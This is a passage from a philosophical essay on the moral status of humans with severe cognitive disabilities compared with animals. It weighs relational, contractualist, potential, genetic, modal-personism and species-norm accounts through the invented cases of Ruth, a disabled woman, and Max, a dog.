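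Other defenders of favouring humans also differ in how much they claim. In *The Human Factor*, Goodyer (2024) defends the view that we are morally permitted to favour human interests over those of animals. That view would permit people to favour Sesha but not require them to. The philosopher Kieran Setiya claims more in *Humanism* (2019). He holds that we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. He says his view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. Only the claim about rights would rule out using Sesha, and it needs its own argument, because having more reason to care about someone doesn't give her a right against being used.

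### "Human" as a moral concept

Cora Diamond, Stephen Mulhall and Peter Byrne think "human being" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. "Cruel" is another, since calling an act cruel both describes and criticises it. They therefore think it is a mistake to start with the biological fact of being human and then look for a reason why it matters. In learning the concept "human being", a child learns that human beings have names and that we don't eat them, even when they are dead. The rule about the dead can't depend on their present capacities, because they have none, and we don't arrive at it by first classifying them as *Homo sapiens* and then applying a principle.

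In *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, Chappell defends the related idea that we have to identify a creature as a person before we can see and interpret it as one, and that we typically identify persons along biological lines. Parents, for example, talk to a newborn without first testing whether he is rational.

Mulhall says we treat severely disabled people as fully human because they are fellow human beings, not because we have overestimated their capacities. He attributes their inability to share fully in our common life to "the shocks and ills to which all human flesh and blood is heir". On his view, a severe cognitive disability is a grave misfortune but does not lower anyone's status. McMahan would ask why the same limited capacities aren't a misfortune for a dog. A follower of Mulhall can reply that anyone who asks this hasn't understood the concept of a human being, though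 that is unlikely to persuade the person asking. Many disabled people would object instead that disability isn't a misfortune at all.

This approach has a good answer to the complaint that fellowship explains equal treatment without justifying it. Byrne thinks we can criticise a moral practice only by drawing on insights from other parts of our moral life, so a justification can also come from within that life. He also refuses to ground respect for humans in their rational nature. He doubts that "rational beings deserve respect" is any more evident than "human beings deserve respect", and he thinks the appeal to rationality leaves out much of what makes human life important to us.

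But learning a concept can include learning to treat people badly. People who learned the word "heathen" often also learned to treat heathens terribly. Byrne can reply that other parts of our moral life give us reasons to reject that treatment. Singer can use the same method to argue against favouring humans, however, because the idea that we should treat like cases alike is as much a part of our moral life as the idea that we don't eat our grandfathers. Even if moral criticism has to come from inside our moral life, we still have to decide which of these convictions should take priority.

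It is also unclear who counts as a human being in this moral sense. The concept needn't match the biological species, and philosophers who share this approach disagree about whether it includes a newly created embryo. If an embryo can fall outside the concept, we need to know why an infant with anencephaly can't. The people who murdered psychiatric patients in Nazi Germany had also learned the word "human". Diamond and Mulhall can say that the killers betrayed the concept. That seems right, but it means that how people use the word doesn't settle what the concept requires of them.

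This approach may not solve the problem of the Martians either. Mulhall ties our recognition of one another to a distinctively human form of life, which a Martian wouldn't share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear whether he or Diamond would require an intelligent Martian to respect even humans without cognitive disabilities. If they wouldn't, Sesha and McMahan would at least be equals from the Martian's point of view, but neither would be protected from mistreatment.

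## Relationships as a source of equal status

Scanlon's tie of birth connects every human with every other, which makes it a very thin relationship. Most people with severe cognitive disabilities also have closer relationships, with family members and with people who know their everyday preferences. IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Value of Relationships* argues that the usual debate over whether moral status depends on individual attributes or species membership leaves out the possibility that it comes from relationships like these.

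Two invented cases help test the idea that being loved confers moral status. Ruth is thirty and has a radical cognitive disability. Her parents left her at the hospital after she was born, and she has lived since then with paid carers who come and go. Max is a dog. His owner lives alone, talks to him all day and has spent her savings on his operations. Someone who believes in human equality wants a theory on which Ruth has full moral status and Max doesn't, but on this view Max seems to have a stronger claim to it than Ruth does.

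### Whom a relationship binds

Suppose Ruth has a devoted sister. On one view, the sister must treat Ruth as her moral equal, while everyone else only has to respect the sister's duty, much as we respect a stranger's promise to a friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an agent-relative status and says McMahan appears to accept something like it. Ruth would have full moral status for her sister but not for the nurse. On a weaker version, even the sister only has to act as if Ruth had that status.

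Another view is that a relationship can give everyone a reason to treat Ruth as an equal for her own sake. Only a reason of this kind would amount to full moral status in the ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status, it is doubtful that relationships can provide one, because they normally give reasons only to particular people.

The difference matters most when the relatives are gone. If Ruth is protected only because other people respect her sister's duty, she loses that protection when her sister dies. The real Ruth never had a sister, so she never had this protection. To protect her, a theory must explain how a relationship creates duties for people outside it, or rest on a relationship that nobody can end.

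### Some mother's child

Kittay thinks that our identities come partly from our social relations, and that moral status and moral duties come with those identities. She defines a social relation as "a place in a matrix of relationships embedded in social practices", in a passage quoted in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies* (Häyry, 2016). A daughter has such a place even if she doesn't know it, and it determines who should feed her, who sits by her hospital bed and who grieves if she dies. Kittay points out that parents mourn a baby with anencephaly, but not a tumour they had mistaken for a pregnancy.

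Kittay connects this with the saying that everyone is "some mother's child". People say it about an enemy soldier or a homeless man when others have stopped seeing him as human. Unlike rationality, which a person could have alone, being a mother's child requires having been mothered by someone else. The mother needn't be a woman or a biological parent, since Kittay defines mothering as care for someone dependent and vulnerable.

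This helps Ruth, because newborns can't keep themselves alive, so somebody must have fed her and kept her warm, whatever her parents did. The account is weakest for a newborn whom everyone abandons before anyone has cared for her. She would have no place in the matrix when she most needed one, unless birth gave it to her, in which case her status would rest on the tie of birth rather than on care.

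Kittay's step from the carers' duties to everyone's is less clear. Vehmas and Curtis (2017), in *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, draw on her argument that parents can't do their job unless hospitals, schools and the rest of society recognise their child's worth. Respecting the bond between parents and children therefore commits society to some responsibility for all children, especially when their parents aren't there. That is a good reason to support parents, but Ruth has no parents. To show that everyone has duties to Ruth, Kittay needs the further principle that everyone owes any mother's child the treatment a mother's child should get. The principle is attractive, but it comes close to stating the equality she set out to explain.

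Relationships with animals pose a different problem. A breeder may have bottle-fed Max as a puppy, which sounds a lot like mothering. Kittay answers that no dog or gorilla, however devoted she was to it, could be her daughter, with everything that being a daughter involves. Häyry thinks that a purely relational theory should leave more room for such relationships. People already nurse their pets and mourn them as family, and a social practice that gives pets the standing of children could develop, even if none exists yet. He suspects that Kittay starts from the conviction that all humans must have equal moral status and all animals must lack it, then chooses which relationships count to fit that conviction. He calls the argument circular but doesn't hold this much against her, since he thinks no moral theory is watertight.

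Häyry also finds the abandonment problem in McMahan's argument. To explain why killing a newborn is worse than a late abortion, McMahan considered the bond that quickly forms between a baby and its parents, but he conceded that some parents don't want that bond. Häyry adds that the mother may be unconscious and the father absent. Most people would protect the baby even without such a bond.

### Extending Kittay's account to animals

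Martinič (2025), in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay's Framework on Cognitive Disabilities and Moral Status*, agrees with Kittay about people with cognitive disabilities but objects to her leaving animals out. Kittay describes Sesha's actions as "humanly imperfect, not canine perfect", citing Sesha's love of music as an example. Martinič asks what it could mean to listen in a human way if this includes both a conductor interpreting a symphony and someone who puts it on for comfort. She also cites dogs with surprising abilities, such as Betsy, who had a vocabulary of nearly three hundred words. Betsy's example does little to weaken Kittay's position, because Kittay never based Sesha's status on vocabulary.

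The argument about pets is stronger. Owners name their animals, pay for their treatment and make sacrifices for them. Martinič cites a 2021 Sydney study of homeless people who kept pets despite the hardship, and whose pets shielded them from loneliness. The example is well chosen because homeless people are among those whose humanity Kittay says we need to be reminded of. Kittay also says she stands in for Sesha's concern about her own future, and people who campaign for animals do something similar. Kittay blames racism on groups that claim only they have the traits that bring privileges. Martinič thinks humans make the same kind of claim when they treat morally important relationships as theirs alone.

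She would therefore extend the relational view to animals. One model is Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's proposal to treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens because people brought them into a shared society to which they now belong. Delon (2023) also defends a relational account of moral personhood that includes other species and doesn't require cognitive sophistication.

Kittay's earlier work suggests a reply. She can say that her argument doesn't depend on strong feelings, since a father who feels nothing for his daughter has the same duties as one who adores her. A social practice makes someone a daughter, and we have no such practice for dogs. This reply addresses the evidence about loving owners, but not Häyry's point that practices can change.

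The extension has its own abandonment problem, however. Martinič admits that not everyone is close to their pet, and a stray dog or a hen in a shed may have nobody who cares about it. If such animals matter just as much as Max, their relationships can't be the reason. She also speaks of the inherent worth of all sentient beings, which would cover the hen, but then sentience explains the animals' moral status and the bond between Max and his owner isn't needed.

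### Learning to be a person

Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) argue that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar cognitive abilities because the baby can be the "rearee" in a person-rearing relationship and the dog can't. Timmerman and Fischer (2019) explain this view and then argue against it in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*.

In such a relationship, one party tries to turn the other into a self-standing person, meaning someone with the sophisticated capacities of a typical adult. A father might, for example, hand his baby a spoon, say "your turn" and wait while she waves it. On its own, this is only waving a spoon, but as part of learning to take turns and eat at a table, it is also a very incomplete form of something that persons do. Tannenbaum and Jaworska think that the relationship transforms her activity in this way, and that the capacity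 for such activities has the same type of value as the capacities that give adults their high status.

The father's goal has to be minimally reasonable, so he needs reasonable grounds for thinking he can achieve it. That seems to exclude Ruth, since nobody can turn her into a self-standing person. To include people like her, the two philosophers distinguish an end-aim, which one tries to reach, from an end-standard, which one uses as a guide to the next-best thing. A pianist who has lost the use of one hand can't play the full score, but she can still use the score to decide what to play with her other hand. Ruth's carers could likewise treat self-standing personhood as a standard when they encourage her to pick a jumper or greet a visitor. This is reasonable because they owe her a concern for her flourishing, and on this view a human flourishes more the closer she comes to being a self-standing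 person.

Ruth needs only the capacity to take part in a rearing relationship, so her status doesn't change when her parents leave, and everyone has to respect it. Max may enjoy his training, but becoming a person wouldn't help him to flourish as a dog, and his owner's love doesn't change that.

This account handles both cases as long as Ruth can model the activities of persons in some form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it excludes anyone who has some rudimentary conscious activity but can't do this. That leaves out some children and adults with the most significant disabilities, as well as infants with anencephaly. If Ruth is one of them, the account gives her no stronger claim to equal moral status than it gives Max.

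Tannenbaum and Jaworska also leave open whether an individual's species or her own genetic potential sets the standard for her flourishing, and Timmerman and Fischer argue that neither will do. They imagine Anomaly, the daughter of human parents, whose mutated DNA makes her the only member of a new species. She looks human and behaves exactly like a human child with a cognitive disability. But becoming a person isn't the norm for her species, so by the species standard she has a lower status than a human child who is just like her. Her parents might have reasons of their own to raise her as a person, but a dog owner could have such reasons too, if a beloved but delusional relative's dying wish were that she raise the dog as a person. It would be absurd if that raised the dog's status.

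The potential standard gives a worse result. Timmerman and Fischer describe two babies with equally severe disabilities, one caused by a genetic defect and the other by a problem during development. Only the second baby ever had the genetic potential to become a self-standing person, so on this standard only she has the higher status. Anomaly is a far-fetched case, but many real people have cognitive disabilities with genetic causes, and Ruth may be one of them. A defender who wants to include her will prefer the species standard. But then her species again separates her from Max, and the rearing relationship no longer explains the difference.

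### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps a person can meet a demanding condition for moral status with somebody else's help. Scanlon's trustee, for instance, would object on Ruth's behalf to any principle that she could reasonably reject if she could assess it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Scanlon says that severely disabled humans have reason to want whatever any human has reason to want, so far as they can benefit from it. Ruth's trustee could therefore reject a rule that allowed painful experiments on her, but would have no reason to insist on a university place for her.

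Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers give the helper a larger role, as a "mental prosthesis". They think a trustee can do part or all of someone's thinking without substituting the trustee's own ideas, much as an artificial leg does some of the work of a missing leg without entirely taking its place. Suppose Ruth relaxes near water and turns away from noisy rooms. A carer who has watched her for years might conclude, reasoning from Ruth's own preferences, that she would be happier in the quiet house by the canal. With enough help of this kind, Ruth might have a conception of the good that is recognisably her own, which would bring her closer to meeting Rawls's minimum.

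Francis and Silvers don't claim that the status of people with the most significant disabilities could rest on such help, and they acknowledge difficulties with the proposal. One is that the less Ruth contributes, the more the trustee decides for her, whereas someone with an artificial leg still decides where to go. If the trustee does all the thinking, it is hard to see how any of it is Ruth's. Even devoted carers can confuse what someone wants with what they want for her.

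Ruth doesn't need a family to represent her, because a court could appoint a guardian. But if she had moral status only while she had a guardian, officials could take it away by leaving the post vacant. If it is enough that someone *could* represent her, Max qualifies too, since his owner knows what he likes and could object on his behalf to a painful experiment. Scanlon leaves open whether trusteeship is appropriate for animals. Defenders of the prosthesis could argue that thinking on behalf of a dog is harder than thinking on behalf of a human, but a dog that fetches its lead makes its wishes clearer than some people can. Appointing a trustee is a good way to respect a status that someone already has, but it doesn't explain why Ruth has that status.

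### Acceptance by a community

Vehmas and Curtis agree with McMahan that certain psychological capacities are enough for full moral status, but deny that they are necessary. They expect most people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities to have these capacities. For the others, they propose that moral worth comes from the "human community relation". A person stands in this relation if she was born to humans, humans brought her up and cared for her, and the community treats her as human, whether or not she votes, works or makes friends.

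Vehmas and Curtis first try to show that a relation can give something a value that everyone must respect. An original painting by a great artist seems more valuable than an atom-for-atom copy. Someone alone on a desert island with a dead body ought to treat it respectfully, although it has no mind and there is nobody else to offend. The painting and the body have this value because of their relation to the artist and to the person who has died. Vehmas and Curtis think the human community relation works in the same way. Unlike parenthood, which strengthens duties that only parents have, membership of the human community creates duties for every rational agent.

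Vehmas and Curtis's examples are not enough to establish equal status. Someone who slashes a painting does wrong but doesn't wrong the painting, and respect for a corpse may be respect for the person who died. Vehmas and Curtis grant that a painting has no "sake", but reply that a thing can be an end in itself without one. They could make more of the fact that Ruth does have a sake, since she can be happy or miserable. The relation therefore doesn't have to create her moral status, only raise it. But it has to raise her status to the level of McMahan's, and neither example shows that it can.

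Ruth has equal status on this account because her carers bring her up as a human. But suppose they kept her tied to a bed and everyone in the country thought this normal. If status depends on being treated as human, a community would have less to answer for the worse it behaved. Vehmas and Curtis could say that a community can't expel someone it has taken in, but that would not protect someone it never took in. They could also say that being born to humans is enough, but they insist that the relation isn't purely biological.

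Vehmas and Curtis observe that even a doting owner loves a dog as a dog. She feeds him from a dish on the floor and makes him sit under the table in the pub. Nobody fully takes a dog into the human community, and the nature of dogs limits how far anyone could. This is true of most owners, though one can imagine an eccentric who sets a place for her dog at dinner. Vehmas and Curtis would answer that the whole community has to accept him. They also say that the value bestowed on humans carries more weight than the value bestowed on pets, but admit that this is very difficult to justify theoretically.

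Relationships also bring back the problem of degrees because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can be stronger or weaker. A popular mayor is more deeply involved in her community than Ruth is, so if involvement confers status, someone has to explain why greater involvement doesn't confer higher status. Vehmas and Curtis require only that the community take Ruth in, which amounts to another threshold. On their view, this threshold excludes infants with anencephaly, because one can no more care for a being with no consciousness than for a table. They conclude that such infants are worth less than most animals.

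### Recognising oneself in someone else

In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba rely on an imaginary agreement instead of an actual community. As in Rawls's theory, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they will have. Each person looks after her own interests, so she will want rights for anyone in whom she can recognise herself.

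She can do this in two ways. She can imagine living another life, say as an Egyptian pharaoh who worries about the Nile. Or she can reflect that she might have had that life if things had gone differently, as the pharaoh might when he looks at a slave. Bauer and Svolba concede that she can't imagine being Ruth any more than she can imagine being Max, because a rational person can't imagine away her own rationality. But a slight difference in our chromosomes or a car crash could have left any of us without rational capacities, whereas no slight difference would have made any of us a dog. The contractors therefore extend justice to Ruth but not to Max. Max still has moral claims because he can suffer, and justice would also cover any animals that turned out to be rational selves.

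This argument includes Ruth even if nobody loves her or knows that she exists, and Max's status doesn't change because his owner loves him. The argument also avoids a weakness of Narveson's bargain, because nobody behind the veil knows whether they were born with a disability.

However, the contractors protect Ruth out of concern for themselves. A contractualist can fairly reply that the veil turns self-interest into impartiality, but we still have to decide whose positions the contractors must consider. Mark Rowlands thinks they should worry about turning out to be animals. Bauer and Svolba object that we can't really imagine being an animal, but by their own account we can't imagine being Ruth either, so the argument depends on the claim that we could have been her.

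Some philosophers, including McMahan, according to Bauer and Svolba, hold that we are essentially persons, in which case none of us could have been a human without rational capacities. The reply is that the organism that became me could have developed differently, and that I would care how others treated it even if it wasn't strictly me. I probably would, but it is less obvious why this should make me care about Ruth, who developed from a different embryo.

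### The price of getting both cases right

The contract account still handles the two cases best. It includes Ruth no matter how severe her disability is or who has left her, and it excludes Max no matter how much his owner loves him. Tannenbaum and Jaworska's account does almost as well, and it has the advantage that Ruth's status doesn't depend on what self-interested people would choose. But it can't include her if she can't do any of the things that persons do, even incompletely.

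Both accounts succeed because they don't require an actual relationship. Ruth can qualify without a mother, carer or guardian if she has a capacity that someone could have nurtured, or a life that could have been ours. Kittay would probably see this as a serious loss, since the care that people like Sesha actually receive was supposed to be central.

But Ruth's case gives us a reason to accept it. Most people think her parents wronged her by leaving, or at least that the rest of us would have wronged her if nobody had taken their place. She had a claim to be brought up as a child, which no puppy has, and she had it before anyone had begun to raise her. Kittay can say that Ruth was already her parents' daughter, but on the first day of her life that means little more than that she had been born to them.

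## Belonging to a rational kind, and what a person could have been

On the day she was born, Ruth could do about as little as a newborn puppy. But unlike puppies, babies usually grow up to reason and plan. Several philosophers have tried to base equal moral status on a difference of this sort. On their views, a human needs some connection with rationality to have that status, but doesn't have to be rational.

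Whether this helps someone depends on why she can't reason. Suppose Ruth's disability is genetic, and nobody with her genes could have become a rational agent. Suppose also that Daniel has much the same abilities as Ruth, but was developing typically until his brain went without oxygen during birth. Ranking Daniel above Ruth for that reason would be bizarre, so a theory that includes only Daniel won't satisfy anyone who believes in human equality.

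### Potential

The simplest proposal is that a being has full moral status if it has sophisticated cognitive capacities or can develop them while remaining the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rahul Kumar for the idea that potential is enough, and says it comes much closer to including everyone than the other individual attributes philosophers have proposed. It includes nearly all infants and, at least for now, excludes dogs. It also excludes Daniel as he is today, though a defender could extend it to anyone who once had the potential. That would still exclude Ruth, who never had it.

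One could include Ruth by using "potential" more broadly. Someone has the potential to reason if she would reason in some other circumstances, so whether Ruth has it depends on which circumstances count. Elizabeth Harman once held a strict view, on which a fetus that is going to die as a fetus lacks the relevant potential. At the other extreme, any living thing would reason if the world were different enough, so Ruth has the potential, but so do Max and an oak tree.

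Another objection, from Joel Feinberg, is that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army, and likewise being a potential person doesn't give someone the rights of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply. We offer scholarships and music camps to children who show promise as musicians. A seven-year-old can't vote, but we would wrong her if we didn't prepare her to vote later. So potential can give someone claims now, even if they differ from the claims she will have once she develops it. These may include a claim not to be killed, because killing her would destroy that potential.

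This may answer Feinberg, but it doesn't help Ruth, because a claim to lessons that is based on a child's promise does not extend to a child without that promise.

### The genetic basis for moral agency

Matthew Liao bases moral status on a being's genes rather than on what it can become. On his account, having the genetic basis for moral agency is enough for full moral status, whether or not the being ever develops into a moral agent. Daniel's injury did not change his genes, so he qualifies, as does anyone who has lost the capacity to reason because of illness or an accident.

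Ruth's position is less clear. McMahan allowed that people with congenital cognitive limitations like hers might have different genes for brain growth from other people, or that the genes might merely operate differently. If Ruth has the usual genes and something stops them from working, she has the whole genetic basis for moral agency. If some of them are missing, we have to decide whether the rest still count as that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this distinction conceptually difficult and morally uncertain. A geneticist could find out which genes Ruth lacks and what they normally do, but no test would show how many can be missing before the basis is gone. It would also be strange if her right not to be killed depended on whether her genes were missing or just not working.

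The better-known objection is that almost every human embryo has the genetic basis for moral agency, so if that basis is enough for full moral status, an embryo has the same status as an adult. Liao's defender can still use Thomson's argument to permit abortion, if she can answer McMahan's objection to it. But that argument doesn't apply to a fertility clinic's spare frozen embryos, since they aren't using anybody's body, so on Liao's view discarding them would be killing on a large scale.

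People who already think embryos have full moral status will welcome this. For everyone else, the natural fix is to require consciousness as well, which excludes early embryos but also infants with anencephaly. We would still need to know why the genes matter. Feinberg's potential president has at least some prospect of taking office, but a person can have the genetic basis for an ability and no prospect of ever having the ability itself.

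### Someone who could have been a person

Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argued that most people who rank humans above animals accept a view he calls modal personism, rather than favouring a species. ("Modal" refers to what is possible or could have been.) He defines a person as someone who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A modal person could have been a person, but is not one and can no longer become one.

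According to McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, Kagan proposes that if two beings have comparable minds and neither is a person, but only one is a modal person, that one has higher status. On this account, modal persons only rank above animals with similar minds, and an animal with a sufficiently better mind could still count for more than Daniel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead presents the view as making modal persons the equals of typical humans.

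Jonathan Surovell does aim at equality. On his view, a being has full moral status if it already has some moral status and either has had advanced cognitive capacities, can still develop them, or would have had them but for luck. He thinks this includes humans with radical cognitive disabilities and excludes most animals, because disability is a matter of luck and species membership is not.

Both views seem to include Daniel. For Ruth, Kagan's answer depends on the metaphysical question of whether she could have existed with different genes. Kagan imagined a human who lacks the genes for a brain that could support a person, and who could not have existed with different genes. He was inclined to say that this human has no higher status than an animal with a comparable mind, though he doubted that a small genetic change would have produced somebody else.

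So we have to decide whether a child conceived with the genes Ruth lacks would have been Ruth or her sister. McMahan thinks that an adult with typical capacities could not have begun life without some of the genes that directed the growth of his brain. He separates this question from that of what someone can survive, and says that confusing the two makes it easy to disagree with him. A professor could survive a stroke that left him with Ruth's abilities, but it doesn't follow that he could have been conceived with her genes. By the same reasoning, Ruth could not have been conceived with the professor's genes.

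McMahan also holds, more controversially, that each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness. Infants with anencephaly lack that capacity, so they could never have been one of us. The view also rules out most people with severe cognitive impairments, because he thinks most of them lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious. Daniel would still qualify, since he was injured during birth.

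### Luck and the missed field goal

Even if Ruth could have been a person, someone has to explain why that matters. Kagan suggested that her possible personhood might belong with other goods that could have come about. How much it is rational to regret missing such a good can depend on how close it came to happening. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, agrees about the regret. He feels worse if his football team loses because a field goal attempt bounces off the upright than if the kicker misses by a wide margin, but the team gets no points, however easily the kicker could have made it.

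Some sports do award points for what would have happened. In rugby, the referee gives a penalty try if a foul stopped a team that would probably have scored. But the referee does this because the other side cheated, and nobody cheated Ruth. Her bad luck might justify giving her extra help, but it is hard to see how it could justify giving her a moral status that she would otherwise lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection when it denies that status could be "a consolation prize for a near miss".

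DeGrazia adds the case of a mouse whose cerebrum stops working in the womb, before it can feel anything. The mouse could have been sentient, so if what a being could have been matters in general, it should have the moral status of an ordinary mouse. That is odd, because nothing can hurt it. He also compares two infants born without cerebral hemispheres who, like Timmerman and Fischer's two babies, differ in whether their condition is genetic. Modal personism gives the higher status only to the infant whose condition isn't genetic.

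Surovell's best reply is that moral status should be immune to bad luck. Many people think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through misfortune, and losing one's standing as an equal would be about the worst such loss. On this reply, people with severe cognitive disabilities never lost their status through bad luck, so their status isn't compensation for it.

I doubt that this works for Ruth. If she could not have existed without her genetic condition, it didn't happen to her, and she could not have been luckier without it. Luck also comes in degrees. On the account Surovell prefers, an event is a matter of luck only if it might easily not have happened. A one-in-a-million mutation clearly meets that test, but a condition that two parents were almost certain to pass on may not. It would be absurd to ask how likely Ruth's parents were to pass on her condition before deciding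 whether she is our equal.

Roberts (2018), in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will find a reason for modal personism beyond brute intuition. Smolkin (2019), in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, defends what he takes to be the best version of the view, but raises some problems he thinks are harder to answer. Kagan himself said he was not confident that the view could be adequately defended.

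### A dog that could become a person

Suppose a vet could insert a gene sequence into Max that made new tissue grow in his brain. His abilities would increase a little every month, as a child's do, and in a few years he would be a person. McMahan and DeGrazia both use a case like this against Kagan.

One might object that the person at the end would not be Max. DeGrazia replies that you were once a newborn who was not yet a person, so anyone who denies that a non-person can become a person must say that the newborn wasn't you. Max would have one continuous biological life and be the same conscious subject throughout. That seems right, at least if the change is gradual. However, Max might not have much reason to want the change, since McMahan's discount for weak psychological ties applies to animals as well as fetuses.

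Once the treatment has made Max a person, he would have full moral status on every view in this section. It is harder to say whether he has a higher status before then. On the potential account, he does as soon as the treatment exists, because he can then develop the capacities of a person while remaining himself. On Liao's account, his status rises only after the vet gives the injection. By the next morning he has the genetic basis for moral agency, although his brain and behavior have not yet changed.

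Kagan's official definition gives the oddest result. It says a modal person is someone who could have been a person and no longer can be, so Max doesn't qualify while he is still eligible for the treatment. But suppose the treatment works only on dogs under five. If Max is still untreated on his fifth birthday, he becomes a modal person, and his status goes up because he missed the treatment.

The same definition would put an infant with anencephaly, who on Kagan's assumptions could have been a person, in a better category than a healthy newborn, who can still become one. McMahan points out that Kagan needn't rank the infants this way, because Kagan allows that a being with a sufficiently better mind can count for more than a modal person. Still, McMahan thinks it would be more consistent to widen the category to include potential persons, an option Kagan mentions. Widening it creates its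 own problem, because Kagan also suggests that someone who came closer to being a person may count for more. A fetus late in pregnancy is only a few years from being a person, so it would seem to count for more than Ruth, if her present capacities aren't much greater, and a late abortion could be worse than killing her. The wider category would also include Max.

I think most people would say that the invention of the treatment doesn't change Max's moral status before he receives it. If the vet's laboratory burned down the night before, he wouldn't lose any moral status. If we want a theory that doesn't rest on species, we can't explain this by saying that he is a dog. The reason is presumably that he can't yet do or care about the things a person can, and that reason applies to Ruth as well.

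### Reading "could have been"

A defender of modal personism needs a reading of "could have been a person" that includes Ruth and excludes Max. The possible readings differ in which facts we may change. In the last column, the vet's treatment exists but Max has not had it.

| What we imagine | Daniel | Ruth | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genes it has, with no injury | Yes | No | No |
| A small change to its genes at conception | Yes | Yes, if she would still have been Ruth | Depends on what counts as small |
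| A treatment later in life | Yes, if one could repair his brain | Yes, if one worked for her | Yes |
| The development that is normal for its species | Yes | Yes, if she would still have been Ruth | No |

The small change at conception looks the most promising. Ruth might have been a person if a single gene had been different, whereas turning a dog into a person seems to require an enormous change. But McMahan's example needs only one gene sequence, and some human genetic conditions involve the loss of a long stretch of a chromosome. If the size of the change matters, some dogs could one day be nearer to personhood than some humans. It is also hard to see why a change should count at conception but not three years later.

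McMahan has considered distinguishing intrinsic potential, like an infant's, from extrinsic potential, which can be realized only by adding a good deal from outside. This would exclude Max. But an infant also needs a great deal from outside, including years of people talking to her, and McMahan concludes that the difference is only one of degree. He had the same problem with the drug and the brain graft. In any case, a defender of equality can't use the distinction here, because whatever could have made Ruth a person would also have had to come from outside her.

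DeGrazia identifies the worst consequence of modal personism, which is that dogs would rank above some humans if the dogs could become persons and those humans could not, even with treatment. He allows that Kagan might accept this, but nobody who turned to modal personism to protect Ruth could.

We naturally want to say that changing Ruth's genes would repair something, while changing Max's would add something new. I think this is right, but it relies on what is normal for humans and for dogs. That is why only the last row of the table gives the desired answers without an argument about size, and even there the answer for Ruth depends on whether she would still have been Ruth. Someone willing to appeal to what is normal for a species can avoid that question by saying that Ruth counts because her species is normally rational, whether or not she could have been rational herself.

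### What is normal for the species

A species-norm account holds that a being has full moral status if it is rational or belongs to a species for which being rational is normal. Scanlon suggests something like this alongside his tie of birth when he says that the beings to whom we must justify our actions include those "of a kind that is normally capable" of attitudes that respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of the same type to Carl Cohen, who defended the use of animals in medical research. The idea predates both philosophers. In his reply to Kagan, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer notes that natural law theorists commonly defend it and that other philosophers have criticised it extensively.

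On this account, Ruth has full moral status, however severe her disability is and whatever caused it. Infants with anencephaly have it too. Max doesn't, even while he is waiting for his treatment. Nobody belongs to a species more than anyone else does, so the account also gives everyone the same status. And it improves on the tie of birth because it gives a rational Martian the same reason to respect Ruth as we have, and gives us the same reason to respect a Martian with a similar disability. (What kind an AI system would belong to is a separate question.)

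This account nearly matches common beliefs, but McMahan thinks it involves a kind of "moral alchemy". He finds it incredible that "facts about the nature of some individuals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) could settle how we should treat others who lack that nature. The account implies, for example, that Ruth has a right not to be killed because other people can reason.

Facts about other people sometimes give someone a claim, as when a substitute who never leaves the bench gets a winner's medal because of how his teammates played. But his claim depends on the organisers' choice to reward the whole squad, and moral status isn't supposed to depend on such a choice. A defender does better to deny that the norm is about other people. Saying that Ruth is a human being, and so a rational kind of creature, describes Ruth herself, just as saying that a heart is failing to do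 what hearts do describes that particular heart.

I find this more persuasive as an account of disability than of moral status. Sight is normal for humans, which helps explain why blindness is a disability in a man but not in an earthworm. But when people have a right because they can do something, belonging to a species that normally can do it isn't usually enough to give someone that right. The fact that humans can normally see doesn't entitle a blind man to a driving licence. A defender can correctly reply that moral status is a protection and not a permission, but would still need to explain why this protection should extend to the whole species when the licence doesn't.

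### Where the norm comes from

The norm for a species can't just be whatever is true of most of its members. If an epidemic left most humans unable to reason, a defender would still want to say that humans are rational by nature. Counting also gives silly results in McMahan's example of the Superchimps, chimpanzees whose cognitive capacities someone has enhanced. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, once the Superchimps outnumbered ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change. The ordinary chimpanzees would then gain a higher status even though nothing had happened to them. Classifying the Superchimps as a new species wouldn't help, because a disabled Superchimp could then have a much higher status than an ordinary chimpanzee that was just like it in every other respect.

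McMahan also asks which humans set the norm. Our earliest human ancestors may have had minds closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours, and they belonged to the species as much as we do. If we average over the whole history of the species, the norm will shift as people evolve, and it could shift quickly if they enhance their children. McMahan argues that defining the norm as how humans are *supposed* to be is already a value judgment. If some bad trait were nearly universal among humans, nobody would say that a person without it had failed to realise her nature.

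A defender could accept that the norm is evaluative, since our idea of health is arguably evaluative too. But the defender would then also have to show that rationality sets the moral standing of every human, including those who can't reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for views that appeal to a "rational kind" instead of a biological one. If belonging to the kind requires being able to become rational at some point, Ruth doesn't belong. If belonging doesn't require this, it doesn't require anything that obviously matters morally. The defender has to accept the second option and explain why belonging matters anyway. Those who think "human being" is already a moral concept have an explanation, but it has the weaknesses described earlier, and it uses that concept to explain what rationality was supposed to explain.

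### Norms and entitlements

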